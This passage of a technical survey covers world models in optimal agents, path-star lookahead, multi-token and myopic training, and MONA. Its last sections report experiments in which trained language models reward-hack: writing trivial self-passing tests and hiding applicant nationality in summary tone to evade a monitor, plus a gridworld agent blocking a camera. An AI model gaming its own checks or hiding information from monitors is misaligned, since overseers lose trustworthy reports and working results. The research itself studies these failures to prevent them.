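A policy for a single reward still carries some information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy carries $\log_2$ of the number of actions, in bits, for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action per state, whereas a full model of such an environment has 2,000 transition probabilities.

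A wide variety of goals isn't enough by itself to guarantee a world model either. With 20 states there are more than a million possible sets of target states, and the agent in Theorem 2 is optimal for all of them. But its choices only rank actions by their chance of reaching the target states. Longer goals allow finer comparisons, such as between "at most three openings in ten tries" and "more than three".

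*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that observers can also get fine comparisons without a long horizon. In one setup, the agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The observer varies the lottery's chance and looks for the point where the agent switches. If the agent always chooses optimally, ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances are enough to estimate the event's probability with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05. The event can be just one step away. This suggests that an agent needs a model when it has to compare probabilities with many different levels. The goals in Theorem 1 include no lotteries, so the agent faces such comparisons only when a goal involves repeated attempts.

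### An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the model recovered from their choices was more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. When the researchers used goals of up to depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of up to depth 200, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031, and even deeper goals brought almost no further improvement.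 The remaining error probably came from gaps in the agents' knowledge, since even 10,000 random steps provide only about 100 observations for each combination of state and action.

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for these agents because each failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, making its worst-case failure rate 1. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that uses the average failure rate over the test goals. In one form of that bound, failures add at most 1.5 times the average failure rate to the average error, and the rest of the error shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

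The experiment is weaker evidence about what training produces. The researchers programmed each agent to build an explicit model from its experience and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the results show that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, but not that an agent would develop one without being programmed to.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic policy, meaning the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent that flipped a fair coin to choose between the red and green buttons would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

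Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, rules this out by requiring a failure rate below one half. The observer then looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent's more probable press changes. With $N$ attempts, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

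For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and 25 attempts, this comes to about 0.18, compared with 0.10 under Theorem 1.

Cifuentes also shows that if the policy is deterministic, goals that combine only two possible sequences of successes and failures are enough, instead of the huge number combined in the original proof. Suppose the agent can aim either for one opening or for five failures in a row. An optimal agent will aim for the opening only if $P \ge (1-P)^5$, which means $P$ is at least about 0.245. By varying the lengths of the two runs, the observer can make the error shrink roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$.

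The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes points out that the agent's only difficult decision is which button to press. After the first press it can wander at random, because with no deadline it will eventually reach the lever and pull it as often as required.

This result depends on defining goals by true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals were defined by what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time might also make the result false.

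Nayebi studies goals based on observations. In the basic version, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation. An agent with a low average failure rate must usually bet correctly when the odds are clear. But an observer can't recover the probabilities from these bets, because each one shows only whether a probability is above or below one half, so Nayebi adds the lotteries. Even with only the basic bets, a successful agent's memory must distinguish two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets at clear odds. An agent that treats them alike will bet badly after at least one of them.

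### Having a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

An agent could pass every test in the proof without planning. For tests with ten attempts, it could store one number for each transition, the value of $k$ at which it switches buttons. Given a goal about the lever, it would compare the goal's $k$ with the lever's stored number, 3, press a button, and then wander at random as Cifuentes describes. It would never simulate a pull or work out where an action leads. An observer could still recover $P$, because the stored 3 is a rounded version of the probability. This agent contains a world model by the paper's definition, even though its policy is reactive.

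This agent would do badly on many other goals, since an agent that wanders is unlikely to follow an exact route. As originally stated, Theorem 1 concerns agents that do well on all goals up to a given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no practical table could store a separate answer for each. With limited storage, such an agent would therefore tend to compute its answers, perhaps by planning, but the theorem doesn't assume that storage is limited. Doing well on every goal is also very difficult, and even the small agents in the experiment didn't manage it.

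Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem is known for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and only under strong assumptions. A deterministic policy could take the same action in every state, and such a policy would not model the system. Their own definition of containing a model is stricter because the recovered model must predict what each action will do. But it only requires that an observer can calculate the model from the agent's choices, and the agent itself may never make that calculation.

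Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". The theorem supports this claim if it means that a general agent must learn how its environment works. The theorem doesn't rule out producing such an agent through model-free training. Since a network's activations determine its policy, they must carry the information in the model, but the theorem doesn't show where in the network that information is or what form it takes.

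## Training experiments that add future terms to the loss

Proofs about optimal policies don't show which policy a training algorithm will find. Researchers can study this by training the same network on the same task with and without future-oriented terms in the loss. Much of this work uses a small path-finding puzzle that is easy to solve, but that networks trained on next-token prediction fail to learn.

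### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the path-star task as a minimal test of lookahead. In a path-star graph, several separate paths lead away from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them.

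Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 9, and the connections are 5→8, 4→7, 2→9, 8→1, 7→2 and 4→5. The correct path is 4, 7, 2, 9. Only the step after 4 is difficult, because 4 leads to both 7 and 5. A solver could plan by following both paths to the end and choosing the one that reaches 9. Working backwards is easier, since only one connection leads into each node: 9 comes from 2, 2 from 7, and 7 from 4. A solver that works backwards looks ahead without planning, because it never considers the path through 5.

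Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means that the network receives the correct answer so far whenever it predicts the next token. When it has to predict 2, its input already includes 4 and 7, so it can find the connection that begins with 7 without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues.

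A network that has learned the shortcut predicts every node correctly except the one after the start. There it can only guess, so its average loss on that node is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on a two-path graph. The next-token loss does reward lookahead, since only lookahead can remove that 0.69 on new graphs, but training doesn't find this solution.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to the feedback that remains after the network learns to copy. The backward solution is a chain of $l$ lookups, and the loss on the first node depends only on whether the whole chain gives the right answer. A chain with one wrong link usually does no better than one with every link wrong, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. If each link has $|C|$ candidate operations, they prove under certain assumptions that learning takes time of order $|C|^l$. With ten candidates and five links, that is 100,000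 combinations.

The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of each shape: a small transformer starting from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is recurrent. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of paths, as if they had chosen the first step at random. They had fitted their training graphs, so they must have memorised the first steps there. In another test, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. For most graph shapes, the networks then followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

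In a path-star graph, the network fails at the first choice because it never learned how to choose. This differs from the familiar objection that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a model has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but a program that checks the model's output might still recover a good answer.

Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the networks had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task. The loss was still ordinary next-token prediction, so these architectures can learn the individual lookups. The other change, teacherless training, replaced the visible answer with meaningless tokens, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most networks then failed to fit even the training data, but on some easier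 graphs, networks solved new examples. In one of the successful runs, accuracy rose earlier for the nodes nearer the goal, which suggests the network was learning the path backwards.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that stories pose the same problem. A novelist may need to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will later resolve, but a model given the earlier chapters during training can learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to prepare for them.

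### Adding one token to the target

Huang and colleagues leave the correct answer visible and add output heads that predict later tokens. At the start node, one extra head must predict the node two steps away without the node in between as input, so it can't use the copying shortcut.

On graphs with two paths of five nodes each, a network with 16 million parameters and one extra head reached 100% accuracy when trained on 0.5 million examples. Next-token prediction stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of training data. On graphs with five paths, a larger transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on next-token prediction, reached 97% accuracy on the training examples and 20% on new ones, which matches guessing among the five paths. A network trained to predict three tokens at once scored 100% on both.

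The extra head might help only by making the copying shortcut less useful. To test this, Huang and colleagues used binary trees in which every node along the path branches, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token prediction now improved with more data or a larger network, which fits the earlier diagnosis that copying had interfered with learning. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce.

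The comparison is less informative at larger scales. The trees all have the same small shape, so the number of possible problems is finite, and Huang and colleagues warn that a large next-token network with enough data may memorise them all. A perfect test score would then not show whether the network looks ahead. The same concern applies in principle to the multi-token networks, although memorising is harder with little data.

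They also tried two less artificial tasks. In Countdown, the network must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 as $(97-40)/(14-11)$. In 3-SAT, it must choose true or false for each of seven variables so that all 45 conditions in a logical formula hold. The table gives the percent accuracy on new problems.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
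|---|---|---|
| 1 (next token only) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The improvement is much larger on 3-SAT than on Countdown, where it is under five percentage points. The form of the answers may explain this. If a 3-SAT answer uses one token per variable, a network that predicts seven tokens has to compute the whole assignment before it writes anything, and a mistake in one variable can violate several conditions. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. On Countdown, a network trained on next-token prediction already solves 60% of the problems, so the ordinary loss can often produce whatever computation the task needs.

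The 3-SAT network also had 5.3 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 examples, while the Countdown network had 85 million parameters and was trained on a million. These experiments therefore can't show whether the 3-SAT gap would persist with more data.

### How the extra head can teach a backward search

Huang and colleagues worked out the training dynamics for a simplified two-layer transformer on star graphs with two paths of three nodes each. In their example, the prompt is 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight tokens give the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3, so the network has to answer 6.

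The analysed network finds the answer in two steps. In layer 1, each position reads the token just before it, so the last position gets the goal, 0, and the position holding the 0 in "6→0" gets the 6. In layer 2, the last position finds the other 0, in "6→0", in the list of connections and reads the 6 that layer 1 stored there.

The extra head makes this easy to learn because its target is the token two places ahead, which is the goal. In the prompt, the goal always comes immediately before the start, so the extra loss trains layer 1 to attend to the previous position. Layer 2 then only has to learn to match identical tokens.

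Next-token prediction initially pushes layer 1 the other way. An untrained layer 2 averages over all ten positions, so the loss favours anything that makes layer 1 pick up the correct answer more often. The correct answer appears somewhere in the list of connections but never in the position that holds the goal. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct node, and let $w(j)$ be layer 1's preference for looking $j$ positions back. With all weights at zero, the expected gradients are

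$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial w(1)}\right] = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{648} - \frac{1}{100}\right) < 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial w(j)}\right] = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{648} + \frac{1}{400}\right) > 0$$

where the right-hand formula covers $j$ from 2 to 8. Training raises $\mu$, so it lowers $w(1)$, although the backward solution needs $w(1)$ to be large.

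The proof depends on several favourable assumptions:

- The prompt always puts the goal immediately before the start. If the goal could be anywhere, layer 1 would have to learn how to find it.
- The extra head reads the output of layer 1 directly. Huang and colleagues chose this wiring because their trained networks had developed it, but it gives layer 1 a training signal that doesn't pass through layer 2.
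- Training happens in two stages. The extra loss trains layer 1 alone, and then layer 1 stays frozen while layer 2 learns.
- The extra target is already visible in the prompt. In a three-node path the token two places ahead is the goal itself, so the extra head copies a known token and never has to predict an unknown one.

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes a visible target. On the five-node paths in the experiments, the node two steps from the start is unknown, yet the network succeeds, and the proof doesn't explain how. The proof's result about next-token prediction is also limited because it describes only the direction of the gradient at the start of training.

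The analysed circuit doesn't complete the path either. After the network writes 6, it should write 0, but an appendix shows that the same weights produce 6 again and that the gradient is too small to correct the error. The theory therefore explains the difficult choice but not the easy step that follows it.

When making the difficult choice, the eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next three tokens attended strongly to the goal in layers 3 and 4, while the one trained to predict only the next token attended mostly to the start in layers 7 and 8. This is consistent with the three-token network working backward from the goal. But the researchers averaged attention patterns over 544 examples without intervening on them, so they have not shown that attention to the goal causes the right answer.

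If the account is correct, the networks have learned a limited form of lookahead. The two-layer circuit uses the goal to choose the current step, but it doesn't use the other branch or the identity of the start node, and it works because a star graph has only one path into the goal.

### Future terms can also improve stored responses

In the path-star task, each prompt describes a new graph, so stored answers are of little use. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the same graph throughout training. The prompt gives only a start and a target, so the network has to store the graph in its weights.

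Next-token networks have trouble combining routes here. If the training data includes a path from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C, the network often can't get from A to C. To see why, Zhong and colleagues simplify the transformer until its score for moving to node $k$ is

$$\text{score}(k) = M[\text{current}, k] + V[\text{target}, k]$$

The table $M$ stores which nodes are connected, and $V$ stores which nodes lead to each target. Next-token training fills in $V$ only for routes that appear in the data.

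Predicting a second token adds a transfer matrix, which converts scores for the next node into scores for the node after it. This matrix gradually learns the graph's connections. If it has learned that $k$ leads to $k'$, and a training path to the target passes through $k'$, the loss on the second token raises $V[\text{target}, k]$, even if no training path to that target passes through $k$. In a test with the transfer matrix fixed to the true graph, the average entry in $V$ was 0.63 for routes in the data, 0.34 for routes that the second-token loss could in theory add, and −0.01 for the rest.

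The process resembles the value learning in the A/B example, where training carried the value of the prize at B back to A. After training, the simplified network adds two stored numbers for each possible next node and picks one with a high total, without simulating the route. A future-oriented term can therefore make an agent better at finding paths by improving these stored numbers. The full transformers in the experiments may do more than this, but their higher accuracy alone isn't enough to show that they do.

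The extra loss on the second token also put some weight on connections that don't exist. These weights were small, averaging 0.16 in $M$ compared with 1.90 for true connections.

On random graphs with 100 nodes, the hardest questions required the network to take three or more steps before reaching a node with an observed route to the target. Next-token prediction got 30.8% of these right, two-token prediction with parallel heads got 36.1%, and the best two-token design got 43.8%. Parallel heads did slightly worse than next-token prediction on routes the network had already seen. On graphs with 300 nodes, the result depended on the network's width, because extra targets compete for capacity when the network is small. With 120-dimensional representations, a basic two-token network scored 50% on questions that needed two such steps, and next-token prediction scored 56%. With 320 dimensions,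 the two-token network scored 57% and next-token prediction still scored 56%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested their designs on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. The table shows accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Training method | 100 paths per length | 500 paths per length |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 45.62 | 77.94 |
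| Two tokens, parallel heads | 42.42 | 76.27 |
| Two tokens, one-layer transformer as transfer layer | 51.25 | 79.32 |
| Two tokens, next-token injection and six-layer transfer layer | 52.84 | 85.70 |

Parallel heads, the family that Huang and colleagues use, did worse than next-token prediction at all five data sizes. The version with a one-layer transformer beat next-token prediction by 5.6 points on the smallest training set but by only 1.4 on the largest. The most elaborate version kept its advantage, with gains of 7.2 and 7.8 points on the same two sets, which suggests that multi-token prediction does more than save data.

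That version uses next-token injection, which gives the transfer layer the true next node during training. The transfer layer no longer has to work out two steps at once, so injection seems to reduce the pressure to look ahead. Injection still helps, probably because it makes the graph's connections easier to learn. In one comparison, it raised the gap between the transfer layer's weights for real and nonexistent connections from 0.83 to 4.06. This fits the view that much of the gain comes from better stored knowledge of the graph.

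### The task affects the internal horizon more than the loss does

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used their compressed summaries to compare networks with the same architecture, trained with next-token or multi-token prediction. One discrete code, $A$, summarises the activations from the prompt, and another, $B$, summarises the network's final state at a later output position. The mutual information between them is

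$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The measure is zero if the codes are independent, and it grows as an observer can learn more about one code from the other. Each network's values were divided by its largest value across output positions.

On an artificial grammar, where nearby symbols mostly determine what can come next, the value fell to about a fifth of its starting level by the tenth position, but it stayed high on path-finding. For short paths, the activations from the prompt carried more information about the second unknown node than about the first, which again suggests that the networks work back from the goal. Both types of network showed all of these results. Multi-token prediction slightly slowed the decline on the grammar and made the values a little more even on long paths.

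Accuracy on the long paths was 85% with multi-token prediction and 60% without it, yet the measured horizon changed only slightly. Part of the reason may be that each network's mutual information was divided by its own maximum, which shows how the information is spread over future steps but hides the total amount. Mutual information also doesn't show whether the network has the right path. On short paths the next-token network was slightly more accurate, at 92% against 88%, so the ordinary loss can be enough when the task requires looking ahead.

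The researchers also compared how much the prompt activations revealed about a correct path that the network didn't write with how much they revealed about an incorrect decoy. The ratio of the first to the second was 7.6 for next-token prediction and 6.3 for multi-token prediction on short paths, and 1.45 and 1.82 on long paths. In both cases the more accurate network had the higher ratio, which suggests that this information depends more on how well a network has learned the task than on which loss it used.

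### Where the extra training signal goes

An added loss trains the extra prediction modules as well as the main network. *ECHO* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that in many designs most of the training signal goes to these modules. It proposes reusing the main network's final layer to predict later tokens, so that the losses for those tokens directly train weights that also predict the next token.

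They compared this with the design from DeepSeek-V3, in which each extra prediction has its own module. The networks had 10 billion parameters, about 1 billion active for each token, and were trained on 600 billion tokens. When the number of extra predictions rose from one to three, average performance on fourteen benchmarks improved by 0.63 points with the shared layer and by 0.16 points with separate modules. The shared-layer network gained the most on reasoning and code.

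These results are consistent with absorption but don't measure it. The 0.47-point difference between 0.63 and 0.16 comes from single runs with three extra predictions. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with one extra prediction, the shared layer's lead changed by 0.26 points, from 0.52 to 0.78. That is less than 0.47, but one repeat gives only a rough idea of how much the results vary. All six of their pretrained networks used some form of multi-token prediction, so we can't tell from the study how much the future terms help compared with none.

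Both designs also give each extra prediction the intervening token as an input, unlike Huang and colleagues' parallel heads. In the path-star example, the module that predicts 2 would already have 7 as an input, which brings back the copying shortcut. A network could therefore reduce this loss without learning the lookahead needed for the first choice, even if the signal reaches its main layers in full.

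Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) think that predicting the exact token at a given distance is too hard to be a useful extra task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, they use an easier target and train their network to rank tokens by how soon each will next appear. A token that first appears $d$ steps ahead gets the score $W-d$, where $W$ is the window size, and a softmax turns the scores into target weights.

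Even when the window is very long, the target puts most of its weight on the next few tokens. Each extra step ahead lowers a token's score by one, which divides its weight by $e \approx 2.7$. If the upcoming tokens are all different, the next one gets about 63% of the weight, followed by 23%, 9% and 3%. A token ten steps ahead gets less than a hundredth of a percent. Most of the added loss therefore concerns the same few tokens that a small multi-token head would predict.

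In a model with 7 billion parameters, token order prediction raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 24.3% to 30.9%. In mathematics, it raised the score on GSM8K from 53.5% to 55.6% but lowered the score on the harder MATH set from 21.7% to 20.4%. Lookahead should not help most with factual recall, so token order prediction probably helps in some other way. At the same model size, parallel multi-token prediction scored below ordinary training on both mathematics sets.

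Zuhri and colleagues also report that token order prediction solves star graphs on which next-token, parallel multi-token and DeepSeek-style training all fail. Parallel heads did solve star graphs in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so whether they succeed must depend on graph size or training details.

### Rewarding the outcome instead of copying the path

A reward for reaching the goal is also a future-oriented term, and it seems better suited to path-finding than imitation of a written answer. In the path-star task, however, it adds surprisingly little. Suppose a network has already learned to copy along a path perfectly and gives probability $p$ to the correct first node. If it receives a reward of 1 for a complete correct path and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is $p$. The gradient is

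$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

Imitation training on the first node uses the gradient $\nabla \log p$. For any given graph, the reward therefore pushes the weights in the same direction as imitation, but less strongly (half as much when $p = 0.5$). The reward shows whether the first choice was right but gives no information about the backward lookups needed to find the right node. The model must still learn a chain of operations with feedback only on the final result, which is the obstacle Bachmann and Nagarajan describe.

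Rewarding the outcome from the start of training would avoid the copying shortcut but make the correct path hard to find. If an untrained network picks each of three nodes at random from 100 possible labels, it will write the correct path about once in a million attempts, so almost no attempts would be rewarded.

Reward and imitation differ when a graph has several correct paths. Imitation penalises the network for starting down a correct path other than the one in the training data. An outcome reward counts any path that reaches the goal as correct, so the network can learn whichever is easier to compute.

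## Training experiments that remove future terms from the loss

Researchers can also measure the effect of a future-oriented term by removing it from the training loss. Dropping the extra heads of multi-token prediction from a language model isn't enough, because ordinary next-token training already rewards preparing for later tokens. To predict the token after position 10, a transformer uses activations from positions 1 to 9. Training to lower the loss at position 10 therefore also adjusts what the network computes at those earlier positions.

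### Two parts of the next-token gradient

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects by treating the network as if it had its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla \ell = \underbrace{\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i}_{\text{same position}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j}_{\text{later positions}}$$

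The same-position part changes the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. The later-position part changes the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions, so it is a future-oriented term that nobody wrote into the loss. Although a text of 64 tokens has 64 same-position terms and 2,016 later-position terms, Wu and colleagues found that the same-position part was consistently larger during the training of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters.

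Earlier studies found that probes on a language model's activations can partly predict tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it doesn't help with the current one. For example, while reading the digits of a multiplication problem, it might start on the partial products. Under *breadcrumbs*, the computation that most helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. For example, working out that a text is about medicine helps the network predict both the next word and the word twenty words later.

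Wu and colleagues tell these apart by deleting the later-position part of the gradient, a method they call myopic training. Each position still reads the activations from earlier positions, and the network learns how to use them. But no gradient passes back through those activations, so the network is never trained to make them useful to later positions. The *myopia gap* is how much higher the loss is for a myopically trained network than for an ordinary one. A large gap means the network needs pre-caching to do well, and a small gap means breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

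### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation should pay. At each position $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the network repeats the current number. When it is on, the network must add up $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, then summing ten stored sines when the switch comes on. The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, so only the gradient from later positions trains the network to store it. A network without stored sines has to compute all ten in one layer, which is very hard for a network of this size.

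The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Chance that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The switch was on 1% of the time, so there was a 90% chance that the network would never use a given sine ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). Ordinary training still taught it to store the sines. A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the activations after the first layer, but it could read the previous ten sines only after the second layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

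Training on later losses causes the network to store a fixed function of the number it has just received. The stored value is useful at later steps, but the network computes it without looking ahead, and nothing in the task requires it to represent a future step.

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, ordinary training reached 99% accuracy and myopic training 26%. In another experiment, with numbers of up to five digits, they padded each number with zeros to a length of either five or ten. On products of two five-digit numbers, the longer padding raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 99% but lowered the myopic network's from 39% to 5%. The padding zeros are trivial to predict, so myopic training does not reward any further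 computation at those positions, whereas an ordinary network can use them for intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues add that the longer input probably also made it harder for the myopic network to find the relevant digits.

### The gap on ordinary text

On English text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40. A network that could not read any earlier position had a loss of 5.33. Reading earlier positions thus lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05, and the myopic network achieved 94% of that reduction, although its earlier positions were never trained to help later ones.

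The myopic network was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where all its capacity could go to predicting the next token, and fell behind as the text went on. To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary network's current predictions, Wu and colleagues trained another network to predict only the next token, using the ordinary network's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's. Preparing for later tokens therefore seems to worsen GPT-2's current predictions very little, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

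Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison. They didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started with weights from ordinary training. Those models may already have learned to pre-cache, and if so, the gap partly reflects how well they recover when training no longer maintains that pre-caching. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation over pages of text.

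Even a reliable measurement of the myopia gap would not show whether a model looks ahead. The same-position part of the loss can also reward lookahead, as it does at the first step of the path-star task, and myopic training would not remove that incentive. A language model could therefore have a small gap and still compute where a sentence is going, if that helps it predict the next word. A model can also have a large gap without looking ahead, as in the sine task.

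### Removing future reward and adding approval

In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can remove future rewards from the loss by setting the discount factor to 0, but an agent trained this way may fail at any task whose benefit comes later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train agents that still act usefully over many steps. They aim to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

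Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Bigl( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E} \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j) \Bigr)$$

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the sum over later rewards with a judgement about the current action:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \bigl( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \bigr)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single steps and apply an ordinary policy-gradient method to each one.

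In the A/B example, a purely myopic agent learns to go Left. If an overseer who knows about the prize at B gives Right an approval of 9, the agent learns to go Right, although the reward at B never affects what it learns at A. If the overseer doesn't know about the prize, the agent keeps going Left.

When the approval equals the true value of the next state, MONA's rule becomes the Bellman rule, and Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that the resulting policy is optimal. If the approval instead equals the return an expert would earn from then on, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. The foresight then comes from whoever provides the approval, and the trained policy can still be a lookup table.

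### Three environments for multi-step reward hacking

Two of the environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and have two steps per episode. In both, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could affect what the model learned about the first step.

In the programming environment, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to solve it. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem well. The reward for the code depends mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passes, with a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

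After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training wrote trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code then returned the list unchanged. This earned a high reward, but the code did badly on tests the model had not written. MONA's model earned less reward but did better on those tests. The comparison used ten random seeds for each method.

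In the loan environment, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality, but in only 70% of cases matched whether income exceeded expenses. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so a model that relies only on income and expenses can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

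The model with ordinary training scored above this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decisions on that tone. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to the limit, and the swap did not affect its score. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

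The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver only one box. An agent can earn more by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the policies for this grid by value iteration, varying how many steps of reward the calculation included. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent delivered one box and stopped. At longer horizons it became more likely to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon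 to solve the task.

They repeated the comparison with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, and got the same pattern. In a further run, they started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this hack. MONA must therefore do more than keep the agent from discovering the hack, since this agent began with it.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

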